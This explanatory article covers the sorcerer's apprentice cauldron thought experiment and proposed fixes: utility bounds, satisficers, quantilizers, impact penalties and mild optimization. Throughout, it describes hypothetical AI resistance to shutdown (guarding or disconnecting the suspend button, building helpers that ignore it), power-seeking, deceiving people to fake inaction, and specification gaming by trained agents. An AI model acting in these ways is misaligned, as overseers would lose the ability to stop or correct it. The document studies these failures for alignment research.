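# Yudkowsky's Sorcerer's Apprentice cauldron: why a bounded task can still reward extreme action

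## The cauldron example: a maximizer with a bounded goal

The sorcerer's apprentice cauldron is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems goals that match what people want. A robot's only job is to fill one cauldron with water. A person would stop once the cauldron was full. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a capable enough robot, choosing its actions by the standard theory of rational decision, would have no reason to stop, because it could always slightly increase the probability that the cauldron is full.

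Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. He presented the cauldron example in *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. MIRI posted an abridged transcript, *AI Alignment* (2016), on 28 December. In the talk's abstract, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent well enough to have it safely move one strawberry onto a plate. Filling a cauldron is a similarly small task. He chose small tasks deliberately, because a difficulty that appears even in a small task does not come from the ambition of the goal.

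The example comes from Disney's film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, the apprentice, enchants a broomstick to carry water for him. The broom fills the cauldron and keeps pouring until the workshop floods. When Mickey tries to destroy it, more brooms appear and carry on. Yudkowsky told his audience that arguing from fictional evidence is a fallacy, but he still thought the outcome "quite plausible" for a machine with a certain kind of goal. His argument therefore has to rest on the goal and the mathematics of choice.

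### The goal in numbers

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky gave the robot about the simplest one possible:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full
U = 0 if the cauldron is empty

He contrasted this with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A robot that took the law literally would have to manage everything everywhere, because there is always some small chance that somebody will come to harm. The cauldron function concerns only one container, and its highest value is 1, which it reaches when the cauldron is full. A goal like this, whose maximum utility an ordinary outcome can reach, is a bounded goal.

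An agent seldom knows for certain what its action will bring about, so it needs a way to score actions as well as outcomes. The standard score is expected utility: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. (That sufficiently advanced agents will behave as maximizers is a premise of the talk.) For the cauldron robot the formula is very short:

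expected utility of an action = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(empty) = P(full)

Here P(full) is the probability that the cauldron is full, given that action. A maximizer with this goal therefore makes that probability as high as it can. The bound on the goal limits the robot less than one would expect. A full cauldron scores 1, the maximum, but the robot chooses between actions, and an action scores 1 only if it makes a full cauldron certain.

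### Two faults and how they combine

Yudkowsky found two separate problems with the robot's utility function. One is that it counts only whether the cauldron is full, while the workshop's owners also care about many other things. On the scale Yudkowsky sketched, they would subtract 10 points if the workshop floods, add 0.2 if the result is funny, and subtract 1,000 or more if somebody dies, among other things. This omission would hardly matter if the only possible results were a full cauldron and an empty one, because the robot's function and the owners' would both rank the full cauldron higher. It matters once the robot has more options, such as pouring bucket after bucket into a cauldron that is already full, because the best outcome by the robot's function may no longer be the best by the owners'.

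Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, described the omission in general terms in a passage Yudkowsky included in his notes to the talk. When a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. In the workshop, one of those other variables is the depth of water on the floor.

The other fault is that the function has no stopping point, even though its only values are 1 and 0. A probability about the physical world never quite reaches 1, so the chance that the cauldron is full can always be slightly higher. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky takes this to an extreme by imagining a robot with galactic-scale technology that dumps enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a tiny gain in probability.

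Either fault alone would do less damage. If the robot's function included the 10-point penalty for a flood, another bucket that raised the probability of success by 0.0001 and flooded the room would change the robot's score by 0.0001 minus 10, so the robot would not pour it. If the function still omitted the flood but the robot could be perfectly certain of success after one bucket, pouring more would score the same as stopping, so the robot would neither gain nor lose by flooding the room. With both faults present, another bucket adds 0.0001 to the score and the flood subtracts nothing, so the robot pours the bucket however small the gain is.

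The same arithmetic explains the extra brooms. The cauldron might not be full because somebody stops the robot first. A second robot with the same goal guards against that, and a third guards against somebody stopping both. Each addition slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so a machine that maximizes this probability has a reason to build more robots. Yudkowsky stressed that this requires no drive to survive or reproduce, and no instruction to make copies.

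Yudkowsky also tried the natural fix of giving the robot an off switch and including the switch in its goal. The amended function gives a utility of 1 for a full cauldron while a suspend button is off, and 1 for being safely suspended once the button is on. This gives the robot an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If suspension is the easier way to score, the robot gains by getting people to press the button, or by pressing it itself. If filling the cauldron is easier, it gains by keeping people away from the button. A further amendment adds a correction term so that expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed. That removes the incentive, but the robot then acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason not to disconnect it or build helpers that ignore it. In 2016 Yudkowsky called this an open problem.

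### A version with a deadline and a margin

The goal in the talk does not say when the cauldron has to be full or how full it has to be, and this vagueness might seem to be the source of the trouble. Yudkowsky specified both in *Task (AI goal)*, a page he wrote for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment. In this version, Mickey tells the broom to finish before 1 pm, and the utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The goal is now limited in space and time, and a modest effort seems enough to reach the maximum utility.

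Say the broom has filled the cauldron by noon. Its cameras show a full cauldron, and its memory holds a record of the pouring. But cameras can malfunction, and a faulty memory chip could have produced a false record. So the probability that the cauldron is at least 90% full is very high but less than 1, and one more bucket would raise it a little.

The page appeals here to Cromwell's rule, a principle of Bayesian statistics. It advises against giving a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 to any claim that evidence could bear on. The reason is practical. By the rules for updating probabilities, an agent that starts out at exactly 1 can never move from there, whatever it later sees, and an agent that cannot discover that its camera is broken is a badly built agent. The broom's leftover doubt is therefore a mark of good reasoning, and making the broom smarter will not remove it. What follows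 is an endless series of plans, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last and each scoring slightly higher:

P(full | π₁) < P(full | π₂) < P(full | π₃) < … < 1

A maximizer with unlimited means could not choose a best plan from a series like this, because there would always be a better one. Real means are limited, so the broom prefers the plan at the limit of what it can do. Arbital describes the broom as always able to do better by working harder, "up to the maximum effort it can exert."

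After 1 pm, no action can change whether the cauldron was full in time, so the machine has no reason to keep pouring and checking. The deadline doesn't remove that reason before 1 pm, and a machine that can do a great deal in an hour still has time to take extreme action. The goal also gives no weight to what happens afterwards, so a plan that leaves the building in ruins at 2 pm scores as well as one that leaves it standing.

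### What a price on effort would change

Suppose that one bucket is enough to fill the cauldron, and that the robot's confidence in success is 0.99 after one bucket, 0.999 after two and 0.9999 after three. Suppose also that the designer subtracts 0.001 from the robot's utility for each bucket, to try to get it to stop.

| Buckets poured | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the last bucket | Score after the charge |
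|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9969 |

Without the effort penalty, the robot pours a third bucket because it is worth 0.0009, and then a fourth, which is worth even less. With the penalty, the third bucket still adds 0.0009 but subtracts 0.001, so the robot stops after two. Even a small penalty stops the endless pouring because the gains shrink so quickly.

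However, this fix covers only the actions the designer has penalized. Suppose that the robot, after its two buckets, can also break through a wall and send a stream across the workshop, which would raise its confidence to 0.9999. This takes no further buckets, so the plan scores 0.9999 minus 0.002, or 0.9979, and beats stopping, which scores 0.997. The designer can add a penalty for broken walls, but that fixes only the one omission somebody noticed, and the search then moves on to other actions that carry no penalty.

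One commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on AI risk, objected that a maximizing AI would never stop computing, and that "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer." The expense is a good reason for an owner not to run such a machine, but it gives the machine itself a reason to stop only if its utility function includes the bill, or if an unpaid bill would lead to the power being cut before the job is done.

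### When drastic plans backfire

Even if effort carries no penalty, a bounded goal limits how much drastic action can add to the robot's score, so the example shows less than the picture of galactic technology suggests. After its second bucket, the robot is 0.999 confident that the cauldron is full. No plan can score above 1, so any further plan can add at most 0.001.

Now suppose the robot considers seizing the town's water supply. Let *b* be the probability that this backfires and the cauldron ends up empty, perhaps because angry townspeople break in and smash it. If the plan otherwise works perfectly, it scores 1 − *b*. Stopping scores 0.999, so seizing the water supply is better only if *b* is below 0.001. With a 1% chance of backfiring, the plan scores 0.99 at best, which is worse than stopping. More generally, if the robot already has confidence *p* that the cauldron is full, a drastic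 plan is better only if its chance of backfiring is below 1 − *p*. The surer the robot already is, the safer the plan must be. After a third bucket, *b* would have to be under one in ten thousand.

One benefit of the bound is that it discourages gambling. A robot that earned one point for every cauldron it filled might accept even odds of losing everything for the chance to fill a thousand more. A robot rewarded for filling only one cauldron has nothing to gain from filling more, so it would turn down nearly every gamble.

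Extreme action helps only an agent that can carry it out with almost no risk. For a robot of ordinary abilities, surrounded by people who can resist it, almost every drastic plan has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the cauldron unfilled. The example therefore does not show that every machine with a cauldron to fill will try to seize the world. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) attached a similar condition to his claim that very different goals would lead a superintelligence to gather resources without limit. He wrote that expansion may not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or that compete with others of similar power.

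Even with this concession, the workshop can still flood, because each extra bucket poured into a full cauldron hardly endangers it. The restraint also weakens as the machine's abilities grow. An agent that could take over the water supply with a one-in-a-million chance of failure would score 0.999999 by doing so, compared with 0.999 for stopping. And because *b* counts only harm to the cauldron, a plan certain to drown the neighbors and leave the cauldron full has a *b* of zero.

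The figure of 0.999 also depends on nobody interfering. Suppose the robot instead sees a 5% chance that somebody will empty the cauldron. Stopping now then scores only about 0.95, and the possible gain from further action is about fifty times larger than before. Precautions that would have been too risky at 0.999, such as barring the door or building spare brooms, become worth a risk of several percent. People who might step in therefore make open aggression more dangerous for the robot's goal, but they also make quiet measures against interference more valuable.

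### Earlier versions and a later one

Writers on machines had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice long before 2016. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used it to argue that a machine may act so much faster than people can follow that they learn too late when to turn it off. He also described a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles it can't sell. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener retold the Goethe poem behind the Disney scene and warned that automation, like magic, would be literal-minded and grant what people ask for, not what they should have asked for. This is again the problem of a goal that omits something. But the bottle factory's goal is open-ended, and Wiener's account doesn't depend on a machine carrying on after it has finished its job.

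That idea appears in a footnote to Bostrom's 2012 paper. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It would keep testing as long as this had no relevant downside for the agent and no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raised the number to a million. John Danaher, discussing the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes its central passage, which says that a sensible Bayesian agent would never assign exactly zero probability to the hypothesis that it has not yet reached its goal. The agent might go on to build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. Because the paperclip goal has no deadline, unlike the broom's with its 1 pm limit, checking never becomes pointless. Danaher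 did not know what to make of this, and wrote that such outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once an advanced AI exists.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the cauldron example in a 2017 talk at Google, which the Future of Life Institute published that April. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) turns Mickey's spell into a short program that scores outcomes, predicts the score of each available action, and searches for an action that scores high. The argument does not depend on a perfect maximizer, because the search only has to find as good an action as time and resources allow. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources left over will look for ways to use them. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

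Soares also explained that the goal looked limited, since extra buckets earned no extra points, and became open-ended only because the program maximizes the expected score. The broom follows its code throughout. In Soares's description, Mickey wanted a machine that would use some ingenuity to fill the cauldron and would "not try too hard", but nothing in the scoring function or the search corresponds to that.

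## Agents that settle for good enough

The most natural fix is to let the broom accept any plan that is good enough, rather than require the best one. Arbital's version of this fix sets the threshold at an expected utility of 0.95. An agent that accepts any plan meeting such a threshold is called a satisficer.

This differs from capping the utility at 1, because the cap applies to outcomes and the threshold applies to plans. In the earlier example, a maximizer had to pour a second bucket to get from 0.99 to 0.999. A satisficer can stop after one bucket, because both plans pass the threshold and its rule ranks neither above the other.

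With a threshold, extra work cannot improve a plan that already passes. Yudkowsky therefore counts the repaired goal as a true task, meaning one that an agent can fulfill as completely as possible with limited effort, in a limited space and time. He added that the designer would have to build the rest of the machine the same way, because a subprocess that tried to maximize the broom's memory efficiency would have no built-in stopping point.

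A modest plan also has to be able to reach the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will empty the cauldron before the deadline. Pouring in one bucket then gives a probability of about 0.89 that the cauldron will be full, which is below the threshold, so the broom has to look for another plan. The easiest one that meets the threshold may be to bar the door so that nobody can get to the cauldron.

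When a modest plan passes the rule, many other plans do too. Flooding the workshop passes because it fills the cauldron with a probability well above 0.95, and the rule, like the original goal, doesn't cover anything that happens after 1 pm. The broom's behavior depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If its search tries short, simple plans first, it will probably find the single bucket. If it picks at random from all the plans that pass, it could do almost anything that fills the cauldron.

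### Building or becoming a maximizer

One acceptable plan is to hand the job to a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). It starts from an inequality, in which E stands for expected value and U for the agent's utility:

E(U, if an agent maximizing U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)

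Armstrong reasoned that a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one and does worse. He allowed an exception where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy, which may be simpler if the agent can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless programmers find a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

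The inequality doesn't fully support the title. It shows that a maximizer would score at least as high, but a satisficer isn't looking for the highest score. One commenter asked whether a satisficer with a high enough expected utility wouldn't be content to stay as it was. This seems right for the cauldron, since pouring one bucket and building a maximizer both meet the target, and the rule permits building a maximizer without favoring it. Someone replied that becoming a maximizer meets the target, but merely remaining a satisficer may not, because the agent still has to act to get the job done.

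A commenter called BruceyB found a case where a satisficer does have to change. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she can have 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Her prospects before the toss are therefore:

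as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself before the coin lands.

The example works because Sally decides one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this as further support for his argument, since she would then be acting like a maximizer anyway. But she would act that way only because no less ambitious strategy reaches her target. With a target of 8, her usual behavior would earn an expected 8.5, so she would not need to rewrite herself. The case for becoming a maximizer is strongest when the threshold is hard to reach.

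Other commenters disputed Armstrong's definition of a satisficer, which sets a target for expected paperclips but no cap on how many count. Such an agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If only the first 9 counted, the expected number would be close to zero. The cauldron satisficer has a cap as well as a target, so it can reach its target of 0.95 only by making success likely.

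Yudkowsky describes the underlying weakness by saying that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer. Arbital's *Reflective stability* explains that stability would require it to approve only of successors that think the same way, and a satisficer may also approve of a maximizer. Armstrong later denied even the consistency, pointing out in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* that in some situations a satisficer prefers to become a maximizer, as Sally does.

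A satisficer could also do a great deal of maximizing without ever deciding to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that at many steps in an agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

Armstrong's later post also describes an agent that does not directly turn into a maximizer, because it has an upper bound as well as a lower one. For the cauldron, it might aim for an expected utility between 0.95 and 0.96. A maximizer would overshoot that range, but so would pouring in one ordinary bucket, which has an expected utility of 0.99, so the agent would have to do the job slightly badly on purpose. Armstrong did not think the design was directly useful. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a related approach, in which an agent aims for expected results within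 a target range and uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose how to achieve them. The 0.95 rule leaves that choice open, but somebody still has to specify the criteria.

### Satisficers and power

In 2021 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave a reason to worry about satisficers even if they remain satisficers. His satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that pass its threshold. Turner argues that gaining power makes more outcomes reachable, so a random pick will often be one that requires power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, contains the formal version of the argument.

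A small example from the paper shows how the counting works. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways. One outcome is available immediately, while the other two require the agent to gain some power first. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer is equally likely to choose the outcome worth 10 or the one worth 5. In two of the six assignments, the immediate outcome is worth 0, so the satisficer always picks one that requires power. In the other four, the immediate outcome and one of the others meet the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to pick either, and no assignment makes it favor the immediate outcome.

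Turner concluded that agents choosing only by expected utility tend to seek power whether they maximize, satisfice or even minimize it. Lowering a satisficer's threshold does not remove this tendency, because it does not change which outcomes require power. A built-in bias toward ordinary behavior, such as a tendency to imitate people, can remove it.

The result covers most ways of assigning utilities, but designers don't choose among them at random. The cauldron goal is one particular assignment, and a broom can satisfy it with a bucket. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, and he expects many of the same objections to apply to the theorem's extensions. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power,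 let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This argument is weaker for the broom, whose utility function includes only the cauldron. How the broom picks among acceptable plans is still an open question, and Turner's random pick is only one possibility.

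### Task-directed AGI

The threshold rule is part of a larger proposal for task-directed AGI, a general AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people and does not pursue long-term goals of its own. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts autonomously to pursue long-term goals.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users about an ambiguous order before and during the work, provided it notices the ambiguity. Its designers can limit its abilities to what its tasks require. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value. Yudkowsky expected only a modest gain, which might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult."

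The main disadvantage of a genie is moral hazard. A genie does what its users order, so whoever controls it is continually tempted to misuse it. With a sovereign, that temptation arises mainly during development, before the system starts acting on its own.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether taking orders makes a system much safer. He favored act-based agents, which can work by predicting what a person would tell them to do or would approve of. In an exchange on Arbital, he proposed converting a genie into a "pseudo-genie." When the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the answer and acts as though it had received it, consulting a person only occasionally. Christiano argued that if the original genie is safe, the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only by predicting wrongly. It also avoids the need to involve a person in every medium-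 or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical.

Yudkowsky largely accepted the conversion but doubted that the predictions would be good enough. He asked Christiano to imagine ten barrels that a person can look inside but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but its balls are white, as the person can plainly see. Yudkowsky also worried that a powerful search could find a harmful plan that people would approve by mistake. He thought a limited, low-impact order to make a burrito would be much easier to get right, because the AI would not need to predict what people think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

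Christiano replied that most prediction errors would be harmless. He argued that even without a complete theory of human values, a system that predicts its user's instructions at all well would not predict one that obviously leads to the user's death. In a companion exchange on Arbital, he said that an agent could learn to avoid large side effects if people rejected plans that had them, and that how hard this would be is an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might not be known before a mistake became irreversible.

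Christiano's argument is persuasive about flooding the workshop, because a broom that could predict Mickey's reactions at all would predict that he would object to a flood. The argument is less reassuring about plans Mickey has never imagined, because neither he nor the broom has past reactions to judge them by.

### Mild optimization and low impact

Whoever gives the orders, the agent still has to carry them out without going to extremes. Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to paint one car pink. The hope is that it paints the car and stops, because it isn't trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Mild optimization is this property of doing a job adequately without searching for ever better ways to do it. (One of the alternative names on Arbital is "optimehzation.")

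A threshold permits mild plans but does not require them. If the test is a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car, a plan with a 0.99999999 probability passes, just as an ordinary coat of paint does. Mildness would also have to extend to whatever the agent builds, so building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild, even if it takes the first AI little effort. Yudkowsky thought the quantilizer, which picks at random among good ordinary actions, might be a step toward mildness that lasts, but nobody had a full solution.

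Low impact is a different property: completing a task while changing little else in the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein set out to define it generally enough that even an AI with a dangerous goal would leave most of the world alone. The charge per bucket in the earlier example covered only one kind of side effect, whereas an impact penalty tries to cover them all at once. The version in MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk is:

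U = 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full
U = 0 − Impact if the cauldron is empty

The third bucket in the earlier example raised the probability of success by 0.0009, so the robot would skip it if the spill added more than that to the impact. But if the penalty were so large that even one bucket had an expected impact above 0.99, the robot would score higher by doing nothing.

The difficulty is in measuring impact. Yudkowsky first considered counting how many things an action disturbs. This might work while the robot has a simple picture of the world, but once it learns about gravity, it will conclude that every movement slightly disturbs everything. All actions then carry the same penalty, which no longer affects the choice between them. Yudkowsky's next attempt measured how far each variable ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

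Impact = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(action) − xᵢ(doing nothing)‖

Here xᵢ is the value of the i-th variable in the robot's model of the world, and the formula adds up the differences. It goes wrong in at least three ways:

- **Offsetting good effects.** An AI that cures cancer changes the death rate, so it has a reason to make sure the patients still die.
- **Chaotic systems.** Any action may eventually change the weather completely. The AI has already incurred that penalty, so it may as well rearrange the atmosphere however it likes.
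- **Faking inaction.** The AI can reduce the measured difference by making everything look as if it had done nothing, for instance by tricking people into thinking so.

If the impact measure exempts the consequences of finishing the job, the AI won't stop people from noticing their pink car, but harmful consequences will be exempt too. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI that paints the car with tiny self-replicating machines, whose spread is also a consequence of finishing the job. Allowing people's surprise but not the spread requires a judgment about what is good, which a general impact measure was meant to avoid.

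Armstrong found a further problem that applies to the brooms. Suppose two of them share the job, and either would do all of it if the other stood still. Each calculates that the cauldron would end up full even if it did nothing and concludes that its own impact is almost zero, so neither counts the large effect they can have together.

Yudkowsky wanted to combine a small goal, low impact and mildness because each has its own weakness. With only a small goal, the AI behaves like the original broom. With only an impact penalty, it may search for strange ways to push the measured impact toward zero, and a hard search is likely to find any flaw in the measure. A mild optimizer searches less hard, so it is less likely to find such a flaw, but mildness alone might still allow an easy plan that happens to turn whole galaxies into pink cars. Yudkowsky thought an agent with all three properties was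 much more likely to "just paint the damn car pink and then stop."

### The lazy AI argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask the reader to imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and give it all the work. They argue that a lazy AI would have no objection to doing the same, or to curing its own laziness, "as long as there's a sufficiently lazy way to do so."

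They also doubt that developers could make an AI lastingly lazy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine an expensive international project that trains an AI not to overdo its tasks, and predict that the result would be "something like a surface patch" that would not survive as the AI became much more capable. Their main reason is that pushing hard toward a goal seems a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from past research and do not derive it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* adds that an AI with many goals would want more resources if there were even one it could never fully satisfy or be certain it had achieved.

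The argument about building a harder worker depends heavily on how easy that is, because an agent that minimizes effort will build a helper only if doing so takes less effort than it saves. Suppose filling a cauldron by bucket takes one unit of effort and building a reliable helper takes 500. An agent with one cauldron to fill will use the bucket. An agent that expects a thousand such orders will save effort by building the helper, as will an agent whose single order is to cure cancer, if finding the cure on its own would take more than 500 units. Laziness is therefore better protection in an AI with one small job than in one that handles any order its users give it.

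The helper also has to do what the lazy AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to reliably give a modern AI a goal, and a lazy AI that builds another mind would face the same difficulty unless it understood the problem better than its makers did. It might, because Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AIs smarter than people. Modifying itself could be even easier, if that meant removing a restraint and keeping the same goal. For a satisficer that does not mind effort, the helper only has to be likely enough to succeed, and whether the satisficer builds one depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

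## Quantilizers: choosing at random among good ordinary actions

A satisficer's rule doesn't specify how to choose among acceptable plans. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better plans in a range of ordinary ones, such as those a person might carry out. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the design in 2015, the year before Yudkowsky's Stanford talk in May 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of 29 November 2015, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

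A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. Take a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability. This might be how likely a person is to take that action.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and discard the rest.
4. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

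With q = 0.01, the agent draws from the top 1% of the base distribution, and with q = 1 it draws from all of it. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions in the base distribution.

### The bound on hidden cost

The flood in the workshop is a harm that the robot's utility function omits. Taylor's main result limits such harms without anyone having to list them.

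Let D(a) be the probability of an action in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions that survive step 3 have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1 again. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever is left over.) Discarded actions get zero. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

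Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of each action, which is zero or more. Averaging over the quantilizer's choices gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely ordinary plans for filling the cauldron, and one of them floods the workshop. The top 1% contains 100 plans. If the flooding plan is among them, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, whereas a maximizer is certain to pick it if it ranks first.

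The table assumes that it ranks first and uses Yudkowsky's 10-point penalty for a flood. The probabilities of a full cauldron are invented.

| q | Average probability that the cauldron is full | Chance of a flood | Owners' expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.895 |
| 0.0001 (one plan left) | 0.9999 | 1 | −9.0001 |

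The owners do best with q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 the robot fills the cauldron more reliably, but the added risk of a flood outweighs the gain, and the owners would be slightly better off with plain imitation.

These figures are for a single task, and the risk accumulates over repeated tasks. If each of 100 independent tasks has a 1% chance of a flood, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance is about 10% with q = 0.1 and about 1% with imitation.

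### Optimality and its assumption

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible strategy under this kind of limit. Suppose the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost, and so demands that the expected cost stay within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost function. If the cost is zero for every action except a, this demand caps the probability of a at D(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

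The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, which means the effects that the utility function omits can be very bad but not very good. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out what happens when this assumption changes. If hidden effects can be very good but the possible harm is limited, either maximizing or imitating offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If they can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitating offers any guarantee.

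Suppose that one of the 10,000 ordinary plans saves the town, which is worth 1,000 points to the owners, and another destroys it, losing them 1,000. These cancel out on average, so the base distribution looks harmless. But the quantilizer ranks plans only by how well they fill the cauldron. It might keep the plan that destroys the town and discard the one that saves it, and with q = 0.01 its expected hidden loss would then be 10 points. Taylor identified this weakness in the original paper. It could be common, since small everyday actions may have large effects much later.

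### Tests on three simulated tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers in experiments for SafeML, a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. In each task, the agent received a score that only partly matched what the designer wanted.

| Task | Score given to the agent | True measure of success | Human runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
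| Hopper | Average forward lean | Time before the run ends, plus distance traveled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | 380 |

An imitator learned from all the human runs, while the quantilizers learned only from the runs with the highest given scores, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. A third kind of agent used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximize the given score.

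The maximizers earned high given scores and low true ones in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat the maximizers every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

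This doesn't match the theory well. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that was the one task in which the hidden effect could never be positive. Carey noted that the trained agents only approximated quantilizers and learned from samples of human play rather than the full base distribution. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a flawed score, but give only weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

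### Handing the job to a maximizer

A quantilizer can't hand its job to a maximizer as readily as a satisficer can. As MIRI put it, maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer can build a maximizer only if an ordinary agent might do so, and the cap still limits the probability. If one person in a million would fill a cauldron by building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

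The protection fails if delegation is common in the base distribution. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans hand the job to a maximizer, and these plans score highest. They then make up the entire top 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 delegates every time. A base distribution drawn from software engineers might look like this, because they often write programs to search for the best solution. The bound still holds, but it guarantees little safety when the base distribution is itself dangerous.

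A poor base distribution can also make a quantilizer tend to seek power again. The formal results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. Such an agent has no bias toward ordinary behavior, so it is similar to Turner's satisficer.

### Where the ordinary actions come from

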